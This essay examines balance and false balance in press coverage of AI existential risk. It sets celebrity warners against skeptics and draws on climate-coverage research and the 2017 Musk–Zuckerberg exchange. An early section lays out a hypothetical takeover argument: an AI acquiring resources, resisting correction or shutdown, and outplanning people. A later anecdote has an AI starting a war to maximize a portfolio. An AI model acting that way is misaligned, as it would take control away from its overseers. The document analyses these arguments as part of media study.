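# Celebrity warners against celebrity skeptics: balance and false balance in news coverage of AI risk

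## The warnings, the dismissals and the news habit of balance

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. The idea is decades old, but it reached a mass audience in 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned of it in public. News stories often set such a warning against a dismissal from someone equally well known, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg or the computer scientist Yann LeCun. A pairing is a news item that rests on one named warner and one named skeptic and gives them roughly equal weight. Critics call the practice false balance, meaning coverage that makes opinion or evidence look more evenly divided than it is. Defenders reply that the disagreement was real. Others complain, conversely,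 that the warners got more of a hearing than they had earned.

### The claim and the doubts

The warners claim that people may build a system more capable than themselves, that it may pursue aims nobody intended, and that nobody will then be able to stop it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this reasoning in five steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*.

1. People find it hard to state exactly what they want from a machine. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat.
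2. Almost any final goal gives a system reason to adopt certain intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, acquiring resources and keeping its present goal. A machine that no longer exists cannot finish its task, whatever the task was.
3. A system that can improve its own intelligence might do so again and again, each round making the next one easier. The mathematician I. J. Good published this idea in 1965.
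4. When people notice that the system is doing something they did not intend, they will try to correct it or switch it off. By step 2, it has a reason to resist.
5. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion would probably win that contest.

Hawking and Musk were mainly talking about disasters caused by losing control of AI. People could also cause a disaster by deliberately using AI to make, for example, a new pathogen.

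Writers also differ over what counts as the disaster. Swoboda and colleagues count only extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also include a future in which humanity survives but has permanently lost power, or lives under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. This matters whenever a news story compares famous people's probabilities. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out, some who give a figure for "doom" mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

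Skeptics mainly argue that such systems are remote or would have no drive to dominate anyone. Pinker (2015) argued both in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He wrote that human-level AI was as far off as ever, "the standard 15-to-25 years away", and that engineers would build in safeguards as they went, as they do with table saws and cars. He also argued that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, natural selection made some humans want to dominate, and the doomsayers were projecting this "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines.

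Both camps think that intelligence and goals are separate things, which is why the warners fear a very capable system with a badly chosen goal. Step 2 requires only a task that is easier to finish if nobody interferes, not a lust for power. Pinker addressed this version of the worry, giving the example of a system that commandeers energy and disregards human safety. He answered that it assumes AI will arrive "faster than we can design fail-safe precautions". Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast AI will arrive and whether safeguards will hold against a system that has reasons to get around them.

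Pinker's 2015 description of AI progress as "hype-defyingly slow" has held up poorly. By September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was telling Axios that the company's models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". That does not settle the question of safeguards, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios also cited, judged that existing systems could not yet cause humanity to lose control.

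Some skeptics object instead that talk of extinction is a harmful distraction from problems AI is already causing, such as misinformation, biased decisions and lost privacy. Swoboda and colleagues trace this argument to critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They also found that skeptics had made their case mostly in interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and hardly ever systematically in scholarly journals. A reporter looking for the skeptical side would therefore have found people to quote more easily than scholarly papers to cite.

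### The five figures

**Stephen Hawking**, who died in 2018, was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge who did no AI research and had no known commercial stake in AI. In May 2014, he and three co-authors warned in an article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. One co-author was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote one of the field's standard textbooks. Russell was the only AI researcher of the four, but the headline named only Hawking, and Russell appeared in the note at the foot. Hawking gave his best-known warning in answer to a question about the software that helped him to speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, of 2 December 2014, quoted him as saying that full artificial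 intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

**Elon Musk** runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. He invests in AI and employs people who build it, but he is not a researcher. On 24 October 2014 he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and compared work on it to "summoning the demon". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he had joined a $40 million investment the year before in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain. Zuckerberg was a co-investor.

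Musk's commercial interest in AI has grown enormously since. He co-founded OpenAI, then started a rival, xAI, in 2023; Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported its sale to his rocket company. His tone has also changed. In October 2024, while raising billions for xAI, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). In July 2026 he announced that he had decided to "look on the bright side", which The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* said "conveniently serves his own interests". In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the interviewer reminded him of the 10% to 20% figure. Musk replied only that the risk was "not zero", though he also thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years. Axios still listed him at around 20% that September.

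Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates often appears beside these two as a third warner. In 2023 he signed an open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

**Steven Pinker** is a Harvard psychology professor and bestselling author who studies language and the mind. He does not build AI systems and has no known commercial stake in them. In the 2015 essay, he called fears of computers running amok "a waste of emotional energy" and thought the scenario closer to the Y2K bug (the date error that people feared would cripple computers on 1 January 2000) than to the Manhattan Project.

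**Mark Zuckerberg** founded Facebook, now Meta, and runs it. He is not an AI researcher either, but Fox Business' *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks Elon Musk is Wrong on AI* noted that AI was one of Facebook's central concerns and could become fundamental to its business model. He became publicly known as a skeptic through an interview with Mathias Döpfner, head of the German publisher Axel Springer. CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg is 'very concerned' about ISIS threats* (2016) dates its publication to Sunday 28 February 2016. In the exchange, reproduced on the Italian blog mantellini.it (2016), Döpfner asked whether Musk's fear that AI could one day dominate people was valid or hysterical. "I think it is more hysterical," Zuckerberg answered. His reason, according to Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*, was that machines serve humans by default and will go on doing so "unless we really mess something up".

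He was more careful later. In The Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted him as saying in April 2024 that nothing the field would work on in the next year came near that kind of risk. That leaves open the possibility of such a risk in the longer run.

**Yann LeCun** is the only AI researcher of the five. He helped develop the neural networks on which modern AI runs, and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for that work. Lovely ranked him fourth among AI researchers by citations. He was also a senior scientist at Facebook for years, so he worked for Zuckerberg, another of the three skeptics here. Lovely retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* in which Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and brought LeCun for support. LeCun has since founded his own company, AMI Labs. In September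 2026 Axios reported his view that any figure for the probability of doom is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Commercial interest does not fully explain who warned and who dismissed the danger. Musk gave warnings while building AI companies, though Zuckerberg and LeCun, who also built AI, were dismissive. Lovely's survey of technology executives suggests that the incentive is usually to play the risk down, as most heads of the largest firms did, with Musk the exception. Among these five people, the warners were more famous, but the only specialist, LeCun, was a skeptic. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, collected several articles that already set Musk, Hawking and Gates against "real" AI researchers, including LeCun. Alexander objected that the articles kept quoting the same few researchers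 and left out those who shared the worry.

### Why reporters look for the other side

The balance norm is the journalistic rule that reporters should give each side of a dispute a comparable hearing. Most reporters would defend it first as fair, because people whose views are attacked should be able to answer and readers should be able to make up their own minds.

Quoting both sides also protects reporters, because it gives each camp less to complain about. A reporter who quotes only the warner risks being accused of scaremongering, and one who quotes only the skeptic can look like a mouthpiece for the industry.

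Deadlines also encourage balance. A general news reporter with a Hawking quotation and a story due that afternoon cannot judge whether software could redesign itself beyond human control. Quoting someone who disagrees lets the reporter publish the claim without ruling on it. Finding that person may take only one phone call, while finding out how many researchers disagree takes a survey, and there were few to consult in 2014.

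The BBC's story on Hawking's warning is an example of this habit. Directly after the warning, the article says that "others are less gloomy" and presents Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, as the other side. Carpenter believed that people would remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". But he also said that full AI would probably arrive within a few decades, and that nobody could know whether it would help humanity, ignore it or "conceivably" destroy it. He expected a good outcome despite this uncertainty, but his position was far from Pinker's, and he and Hawking may not have disagreed about the size of the danger.

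Fame is itself a reason to publish, which helps explain why the two sides so often had famous representatives when balance alone would not. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* said that when a pioneer as prominent as Musk worries about AI, "the world listens". Pinker saw a bias in the warners' favour, since disaster scenarios "can always find a worried, technophobic, or morbidly fascinated audience". A quarrel between two celebrities is even better for an editor, because readers already know both parties, the disagreement fits in a headline, and the reporter doesn't have to explain concepts such as intermediate goals. The New York Times published one such story, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, in June 2018.

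The press sometimes contributed to the quarrel. In the 2016 interview, Döpfner brought up Musk and offered the word "hysterical". Zuckerberg picked the second of two options, and Fox Business turned his answer into a headline about Zuckerberg thinking Musk was wrong. When Zuckerberg called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in July 2017, he was again answering a question about Musk, this time from a viewer, as Fortune (2017) reported. This doesn't make the disagreement fake, since Zuckerberg gave reasons for his view and repeated it, but it does mean that the sharpness of a published clash is poor evidence of how far apart two people are.

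News stories still use this format with new figures. In August 2026, Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind put the odds of human extinction from AI at "not zero". The headline also said she disagreed with Musk's predictions, but Musk had used the same words to The Economist two weeks earlier. Ibrahim appears to have disputed his confidence about other things, such as money ceasing to matter by 2036.

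Whether any of this coverage is false balance depends on whether pairing warners with skeptics suggested an even split among researchers that did not exist, and whether it changed what the public thinks. These are separate questions, because a pairing might badly misrepresent the field without changing readers' beliefs, or it might fairly show that experts are divided and still persuade readers that they could safely ignore the subject.

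## When balance in the news is false

To show that coverage is falsely balanced, a critic first needs a claim exact enough for an expert to accept or reject, such as "AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100" rather than "AI is dangerous." The critic then needs to find out what shares of experts accept, reject or are unsure of that claim, and how much weight the coverage gave each side, measured, for example, by its share of the quotations. The balance is false if the coverage makes expert opinion look more evenly split than it is.

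AI researchers may lean toward either the warners or the skeptics. If most of them thought the danger negligible, a story that gave Hawking and Pinker equal space would overstate expert support for Hawking's view, and the complaint that the warners got too much coverage would have some merit. If researchers were evenly divided, equal space would be accurate.

### The climate case

The best-known examples come from coverage of climate change. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies that found 97% of the relevant scientists agreeing that humans contribute to climate change. If the other 3% all deny this, a newspaper that quotes one denier for every scientist who accepts it gives deniers about 32 times as much space per head. Coverage can also distort expert opinion without an even split. *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous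 Gatekeeping* (Rietdijk and Archer, 2021) cites a 2013 count by the watchdog group Media Matters, in which doubters were 3% of climate scientists but 18% of the people major US newspapers interviewed about climate change.

Much of the evidence that newspapers did this comes from content analysis, which is research that codes a sample of news items by fixed rules and counts what they contain. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times for "global warming" from 1988 to 2002. Leaving out opinion pieces and letters, they found 3,543 articles, and they took roughly every sixth one, 636 in all. They then sorted the relevant articles by how each treated the human contribution to warming:

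| Treatment of the human contribution | Share of 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Both sides, with "roughly equal attention" | 52.65% |
| Both sides, with the stress on the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Both sides, with the stress on doubt | 6.18% |
| Only the argument that humans contribute | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff judged that articles that presented both sides but stressed the human contribution to global warming came closest to the science, so they weren't asking reporters to leave the skeptics out. They found that most articles in 1988 and 1989 stressed the human contribution. Balanced coverage became the norm only in 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of skeptical spokespeople became influential.

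They judged coverage against the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rather than a poll of scientists. That was reasonable for climate, because the panel exists to state what the field has established. AI had no such body in 2014, so anyone making the same charge about AI coverage has to rely much more on surveys of researchers.

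Boykoff and Boykoff also coded 367 articles on what to do about warming. They found that 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to measures ranging from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory, and they called this deficient too. In Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008), a blogger agreed that coverage of the science had a false balance problem, but objected that the study confused what the science says with what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because whether emission cuts should be compulsory depends partly on costs and fairness, on which climate scientists have no special authority. A newspaper that reports both sides of that argument may be covering it properly. The same confusion can arise over AI coverage. Researchers have some expertise on whether people could lose control of a machine, but whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms is partly a question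 about priorities, which no survey of researchers can settle.

Newspaper coverage of climate change has since changed. McAllister and colleagues coded articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. Of the 2,662 that dealt with the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90%) matched the scientific view, 150 (under 6%) were falsely balanced and 113 (about 4%) were dismissive. The comparison with the 2004 study is rough, since the later sample included letters and editorials and covered more countries. But they have good reason to complain that other writers still cite the 2004 study as if it described current reporting. Researchers found false balance in particular newspapers in particular years, so we can't assume that AI coverage had the same fault because climate coverage once did.

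### Faults that look similar

Rietdijk and Archer mention that a reporter can also mislead by reducing six or seven well-supported positions to a debate between two. This is a false dichotomy, and it can occur even when the two sides get the space they deserve. People who think about AI may hold that extinction is possible but unlikely, that it is likely but distant, that machines will take control without killing anyone, or that nobody can know. Rollo Carpenter's view was close to the last of these, but the BBC used him as the counterweight to Hawking in 2014, and in a two-sided format it could only place him among the "less gloomy".

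Celebrity amplification occurs when fame draws attention to one view, with or without an opponent. The actors Jenny McCarthy and Robert De Niro, for example, gave television interviews endorsing the discredited claim that vaccination raises the risk of autism. Amplification becomes false balance when a newsroom presents someone without expertise as the equal of an expert. In 2020 the British tabloid The Sun announced that "two experts" would debate when to lift the coronavirus lockdown. One was a professor of international public health. Rietdijk and Archer point out that the other was an associate editor of an internet magazine.

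The dispute between Musk and Zuckerberg is a stranger case because neither man is an AI researcher, so both sides got attention through fame. The Reuters Institute (2026) discusses "epistemic trespassers", experts who make authoritative statements in fields where they lack competence without adequately saying so. Hawking and Pinker could both plausibly fit that description when they talked about AI. But the institute also warns that people can use the accusation to dismiss legitimate criticism, and an outsider's argument may still be good.

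False balance is hardest to tell apart from fair reporting of an open dispute. Terzian (2025), in *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, imagines finding an unsigned painting among a grandmother's belongings and taking it to an art history department. The only two painting experts there disagree about whether it is by a famous artist. The sensible response is to suspend judgment, and a newspaper that reported such a disagreement would inform its readers correctly. But suppose one of the experts used a method that nearly all art historians reject, and the reporter leaves this out. Readers will suspend judgment again when they shouldn't. The two articles could be identical word for word, so nobody can detect false balance without finding out what the rest of the field thinks.

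Terzian also explains how a story can mislead even when every quotation in it is accurate. In 2018 BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" between Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, and a climate change denier. Read refused to take part, and the station replaced him and went ahead. A listener with no other information could reasonably infer that the question was open, because a serious broadcaster wouldn't debate it otherwise. Terzian therefore puts most of the blame for this false conclusion on the broadcaster, who could have foreseen it.

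### Hard cases

Climate scientists have temperature records, but nobody has a record of how often machines more capable than people escape human control. A survey on that question therefore collects forecasts, and expert forecasts can be poor. The psychologist Philip Tetlock checked thousands of expert predictions about economics, wars and markets over many years and, according to the Reuters Institute, found the average expert "roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee". Those predictions weren't about AI, and AI researchers do know things about AI that other people don't, but a majority among forecasters still has less authority than the 97% of climate scientists who agree that humans are warming the planet.

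The definition still holds in a weaker form. If 90% of researchers rejected a forecast and news stories made them look evenly split, those stories would misreport what researchers think, even if the researchers later turned out to be wrong. But a critic couldn't say that the stories misreported the evidence. *How to balance Balanced Reporting and Reliable Reporting* (Gerken, 2019) proposes that science reporters should show what kind of justification each hypothesis has and how strong it is. For AI, that would mean telling readers that the warner has an argument but no track record, and that the skeptic's reassurance is also a forecast. Gerken also defends reporting on untested hypotheses, as long as testing could eventually give them a reliable basis, because scientists themselves value new ideas.

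In a field split 60 to 40, equal time gives the minority 1.5 times as much space per head as the majority, compared with 32 times in the climate example. This still overrepresents the minority, but a story with two sources can't show a 60–40 split. The reporter can quote one person from each side or drop the minority, and an even split is much closer to the truth than unanimity. Adding a sentence saying that a modest majority of researchers disagrees would fix the story. Calling this false balance, as with the climate coverage, seems a stretch, though there is no agreed threshold for the term. The BBC guideline that Gerken quotes, under which minority views need not get "equal weight to the prevailing consensus", contains no number either.

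Balance can mislead when only a few experts predict a very large harm, or when all of them think it is possible but unlikely. Suppose that a hundred engineers inspect a dam. In one case, five say that it will fail this winter and ninety-five say that it is sound. In another, all hundred put the chance of failure at 5%. If the local newspaper pairs a prediction of collapse with an assurance that the dam is safe, it exaggerates the support for a minority view in the first case. In the second it does worse, because none of the engineers holds either view. The two cases are easy to confuse in coverage of AI, since "researchers put the risk at 5%" sounds so much like "5% of researchers believe in the risk".

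People who live below a dam need to hear about a 5% chance that it will drown them, because editors decide how much space a story gets by how much it matters as well as how likely it is. Giving a warning equal time or more can therefore be right, provided that the story also gives the odds, which two quotations alone don't do. Whether the balance is false also depends on the claim. If researchers typically put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, most of them reject "AI will probably kill everyone" but may well accept "the risk deserves serious work". Equal time could then give the warner too much weight on the first claim and the skeptic too much on the second.

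This needs some limit, since anyone can invent a large enough disaster. A reasonable number of qualified people should think the disaster possible, for reasons others can examine.

High stakes may also tempt a reporter to leave the doubters out. Schipani, in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the evidence suggested widespread mask-wearing slowed the virus, some suggested it made no difference, and a little suggested it might make things worse. A journalist who reports all of this may lead some readers not to bother with masks, but one who reports only the leading view misinforms readers in order to steer them. Schipani thinks journalists must take the harm from errors into account, but should still report the disagreement and explain how scientists are responding to the evidence. That seems right for AI too. The size of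 the possible disaster justifies covering the warning, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that many people doubt it.

### The charge in five premises

People who accuse the press of false balance over AI usually make several claims at once. Evidence for one often doesn't support another, so it helps to list each claim with the evidence that would refute it.

1. News coverage gave warners and skeptics roughly equal weight. A content analysis would refute this if it found that most stories carried only one side, or that one side regularly got far more room.
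2. AI researchers were not equally divided. This would fail if surveys put an exact claim to a broad sample of researchers and the answers came out close to even. It would also be in trouble if most researchers gave answers somewhere in the middle, because then neither side spoke for a majority.
3. Audiences took the famous names to stand for the researchers. Perhaps they didn't, and saw Musk and Zuckerberg as two rich men with opinions. Some of the articles that Scott Alexander collected in 2015 even set Musk and Hawking against "real" AI researchers, which would have discouraged readers from confusing them.
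4. Audiences came away with a wrong idea of what researchers believed. Researchers who study this measure perceived consensus, meaning how much agreement among experts an audience believes there is. If people who had seen the pairings estimated it as accurately as people who hadn't, the premise would be false.
5. Public opinion about the risk changed as a result. Polls that stayed flat would count heavily against this, and so would polls that moved only when something else happened, such as the release of a striking new AI product.

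The coverage was falsely balanced if it gave both sides equal weight and expert opinion was not evenly divided. The other steps in the argument concern whether it did damage. The opposite complaint, that the coverage gave the warners equal weight they didn't deserve, needs the same five steps, except that most researchers would have to be skeptics and the public would have to have become too worried instead of too relaxed.

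Someone who is 80% confident of each of the argument's five premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% confident of all five. The climate case shows how one of the later premises can fail. *The Media and Climate Change*, a 2005 post on the blog Inkstain, cites surveys in which the American public repeatedly and strongly accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, after more than a decade of the balanced coverage that Boykoff and Boykoff had counted. A critic who had read only the newspapers would have expected a much more doubtful public. The surveys don't prove that the coverage was harmless, though, because acceptance might have been higher with better reporting.

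## How the press paired famous warners with famous skeptics, and how often

Critics of AI coverage mostly have in mind stories from 2014 to 2018, only a few of which are well known. The best known of the early stories had a celebrity on only one side.

### The first warnings

In August 2014 Musk told his Twitter followers to read *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". His remark at MIT that October was an answer to a question from the audience. Live Science quoted him hedging with "If I were to guess" and "probably", but left both hedges out of its headline. By the following Monday, the Washington Post had also reported the remark, Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, had retold it for Time as a warning "in no uncertain terms", and Fortune had republished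 Kedmey's article.

Musk and Zuckerberg argued about the dangers of AI in private on 19 November 2014, when Zuckerberg tried to change Musk's mind over dinner at his home in Palo Alto. Two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives joined them. According to LeCun, who was there, Musk told them "I genuinely believe this is dangerous" and would not be persuaded. Cade Metz first reported the dinner in The New York Times in 2018. It is good evidence that the press did not invent the quarrel, since it took place some fifteen months before Mathias Döpfner asked Zuckerberg about Musk in an interview. The quarrel was not very bitter at first, and a few weeks after the dinner Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

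The BBC story on Hawking's warning followed on 2 December. Hawking argued in two sentences that a machine able to match people would redesign itself faster and faster, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The story quotes 43 words from him about AI and 66 from Rollo Carpenter, the chatbot designer whom the BBC used as the counterweight. But few readers had probably heard of Carpenter, the headline named only Hawking, and the reporter added Musk's MIT remark in support of Hawking. The story could be used about as easily to argue that the warners got too much attention as to argue that they got too little.

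In January 2015 Hawking and Musk signed an open letter on AI research. *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev's (2018) master's thesis on AI coverage, quotes the letter's central claim, that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was "both important and timely". A person could agree with that while thinking extinction very unlikely. Obozintsev objects that news stories misrepresented the famous warners, who had asked for caution and not a halt. She contrasts the letter with headlines such as Fortune's "We Should be as Scared of Artificial Intelligence as Elon Musk Is". AI researchers signed the letter too, but she mentions only celebrities in connection with it, which shows how easily famous names draw attention away from the others, even in a work that objects to the coverage.

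If Obozintsev is right, the two camps seemed further apart than they were partly because reporters overstated the warners' side. Musk told Fortune in 2017 that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI and saw "great benefits" in it. But he also said that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so reporters didn't have to exaggerate much to make him sound alarmed.

### July 2017, step by step

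The exchange that most resembles the critics' picture began in July 2017, when Musk told a meeting of US state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and asked for regulation before it was too late to put safeguards in place. Vanian (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that Musk also told them a version of a story he had told in a Werner Herzog documentary. In the story, an investment fund instructs an AI to maximize the value of its portfolio, and the AI bets against consumer stocks, buys shares in defense companies and starts a war. This is the King Midas problem again, since the machine does exactly what its owner asked for.

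On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg took viewers' questions in a live Facebook broadcast from his back garden. One viewer had just watched an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* has the fullest version of his answer. He said he was "really optimistic" and did not understand the "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he found "really negative" and in some ways "pretty irresponsible". He granted that people could use any technology for good or bad and had to be careful about what they built. His main argument was that AI would make cars safer and help doctors diagnose illness, so anyone who wanted to slow it down was arguing against those benefits.

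As Vanian pointed out, Zuckerberg didn't name Musk in the widely quoted passage, though the question made it natural to assume he meant Musk. By Tuesday 25 July a Twitter user had posted a link to a business journal's article with the words "Zuckerberg blasts @elonmusk warnings". Musk replied to that tweet, "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He was therefore responding to a summary that already presented Zuckerberg's answer as an attack on him. When another user suggested that he write a piece setting out some strong arguments, Musk replied that a movie was coming soon.

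Zuckerberg responded indirectly that evening with a post about his hopes for deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, in healthcare and self-driving cars. He did not mention Musk, but he noted that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference. Vanian read the mention of the award as a hint that Zuckerberg understood the subject well, which seems a fair guess.

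Zuckerberg was talking about cars and medical diagnosis, which need nothing like superhuman intelligence, while Musk was worried about a machine that "exceeds us in every way", so neither had answered the other. Both could have been right, because AI could save many lives on the road for decades and still be dangerous once it surpassed people. Zuckerberg's argument is relevant to Musk's call for early regulation, since rules that slowed AI in general would presumably also delay safer cars, but it doesn't address whether people could control a much more capable system.

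Reporters also made the clash a little sharper as they retold it. Zuckerberg had called it "irresponsible" to drum up doomsday scenarios. Samuelson (2017), in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the word to people who fear AI, a much larger group. Metz wrote in 2018 that Zuckerberg had called Musk's own views irresponsible.

### How five reports treated the two sides

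Fortune published Samuelson's article on the day of the tweet and Vanian's a day later. The news agency AFP published *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). The table compares these three accounts with the World Economic Forum's page and Metz's long article of June 2018. It shows how many words each of the five quoted from Musk and from Zuckerberg, counting every quotation once.

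| Report | Musk | Zuckerberg | AI researchers quoted | What readers learned about expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson | 27 | 12 | None | Nothing |
| AFP | 44 | 42 | None | There was a "rift in the tech community" |
| Vanian | 73 | 38 | One, critical of Musk | Many AI experts agreed with Zuckerberg |
| World Economic Forum | 19 | 180 | None | AI leaders thought human-level AI was decades away |
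| The New York Times | 47 | 67 | Four | They disagreed, and one called Musk's worry fringe |

AFP's report is almost a textbook pairing, with quotations of nearly equal length and a headline that calls the exchange a duel. Musk gets more room in paraphrase, which covers his speech to the governors, his fear that people would become like house cats to a superior machine, and his plan to link brains to computers. AFP's reporter told readers that the tech community was divided over whether intelligent machines would be "a blessing or a curse", but quoted nobody from that community except two chief executives. This claim of a rift matters most for the charge of false balance. It also reduces the range of views to two and puts self-driving cars and superintelligence under the same question.

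Samuelson opened with "Popcorn, please" and treated the matter as a fight between two famous men. She didn't mention researchers, so it is hard to accuse her of misreporting their views. Readers might still have drawn conclusions about researchers, depending on how audiences interpret such stories.

Vanian came closest to what media scholars call weight-of-evidence reporting, which means giving both views and also saying where most experts or most evidence lie. He quoted about twice as many words from Musk as from Zuckerberg, but then wrote that "many other AI experts" shared Zuckerberg's beliefs. His only evidence was a quotation from Wired, in which Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning at the University of Washington, complained that he and others had tried in vain to educate Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers". Vanian's phrase also implies that Zuckerberg is an AI expert,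 and "many" could be far short of a majority.

The World Economic Forum's page was headlined as an explanation of what the two men disagreed on, but it gave Zuckerberg more than nine times as many words as Musk, partly because Musk had offered only a tweet and a joke about a movie. A writer who wanted Musk's reasons could have found them in his speech to the governors, as Vanian did. The last paragraph described a "general consensus among AI leaders" that human-level AI was several decades off, and added that many experts expected machines to become superintelligent quickly after that. The page cited no survey for either claim, and neither shows how many of these leaders thought the result would be dangerous.

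Metz had far more space than the others, and he used it to talk to people who work on AI. Bart Selman of Cornell told him that researchers were building very powerful systems whose impact "we cannot understand". Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the case for starting to worry now "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, thought both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views were extreme, and favored using the calm years to prepare for more serious ones. A story that quoted only Musk and Zuckerberg could not have conveyed this position, though Hassabis was better placed to judge than either of them.

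The fourth researcher was Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. In March 2018, he debated Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster who shares Musk's concern, at an Amazon conference. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told Harris, according to a recording Metz heard.

Metz also judged that scientists mocked Musk but seemed "to be moving toward his point of view". He cited new AI safety research groups at DeepMind and OpenAI, and work at Google on flaws that let people fool computer systems into seeing things that aren't there. This is evidence of growing concern about AI going wrong, but weaker evidence that researchers had come to share Musk's fear for civilization, since someone can want to fix a flawed image classifier without expecting it to lead to disaster.

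These five reports covered the same event with nearly the same quotations available, but only some gave the two sides equal weight. They are not a random sample, and other outlets also covered the exchange.

In an opinion piece for Quartz, an outside contributor complained at the time of a "clash of the tech titans" played out in exaggerated headlines, and argued that it polarized the public while promoting both men's companies. The contributor thought Musk was trying to slow down his competitors, but gave no evidence for this motive.

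The contributor was objecting to celebrity amplification rather than false balance, and never said that the coverage leaned differently from researchers. The contributor proposed that the press instead cover people using AI to predict Zika outbreaks, find trafficking victims or detect cancer. Those stories are worthwhile, but the change would have removed the discussion of existential risk, which was poor, instead of improving it.

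### Pinker and Musk

Pinker and Musk clashed in February 2018. On episode 296 of Wired's podcast Geek's Guide to the Galaxy, Pinker compared fears about AI to the Y2K scare, as he had in his 2015 essay. This time he also criticized Musk personally, arguing that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars, which would be the first kind of advanced AI that people saw. NYU Stern's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future* also quotes him calling Musk AI's "most energetic purveyor".

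Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that "humanity is in deep trouble" if even Pinker couldn't tell narrow AI, such as a car's, from general AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task, while general AI would handle most tasks a person can. Musk added that a general system would have a million times more computing power and an "open-ended utility function", meaning a formally stated goal with no point at which the system has done enough.

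The difference between self-driving cars and a machine that can do everything mostly answers Pinker's charge that Musk was a hypocrite. Someone can build the first and fear the second, just as someone can run a nuclear power station and fear nuclear weapons. But Musk also helped found OpenAI in 2015, and Metz described its goal as creating superintelligence with safeguards. OpenAI would have been a better example for Pinker than the cars, though it would only have shown that Musk was inconsistent, and his warning could still have been correct.

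Morris (2018) covered the exchange for Fortune and called Musk's tweet a "smackdown". Pinker's more interesting arguments had been in print for three years by then, but the story came only after he took a personal jab at Musk and Musk tweeted a reply. In this case the participants deserve more of the blame than the press, because Pinker himself brought up Musk's cars.

### What researchers have counted

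We need content analyses, rather than a handful of well-known quarrels, to see how the press usually covered the subject. These analyses mostly describe a different sort of news. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. The figures here come from the Oxford Internet Institute's press release on the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was nearly twice the share for academics and six times the share for government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles.

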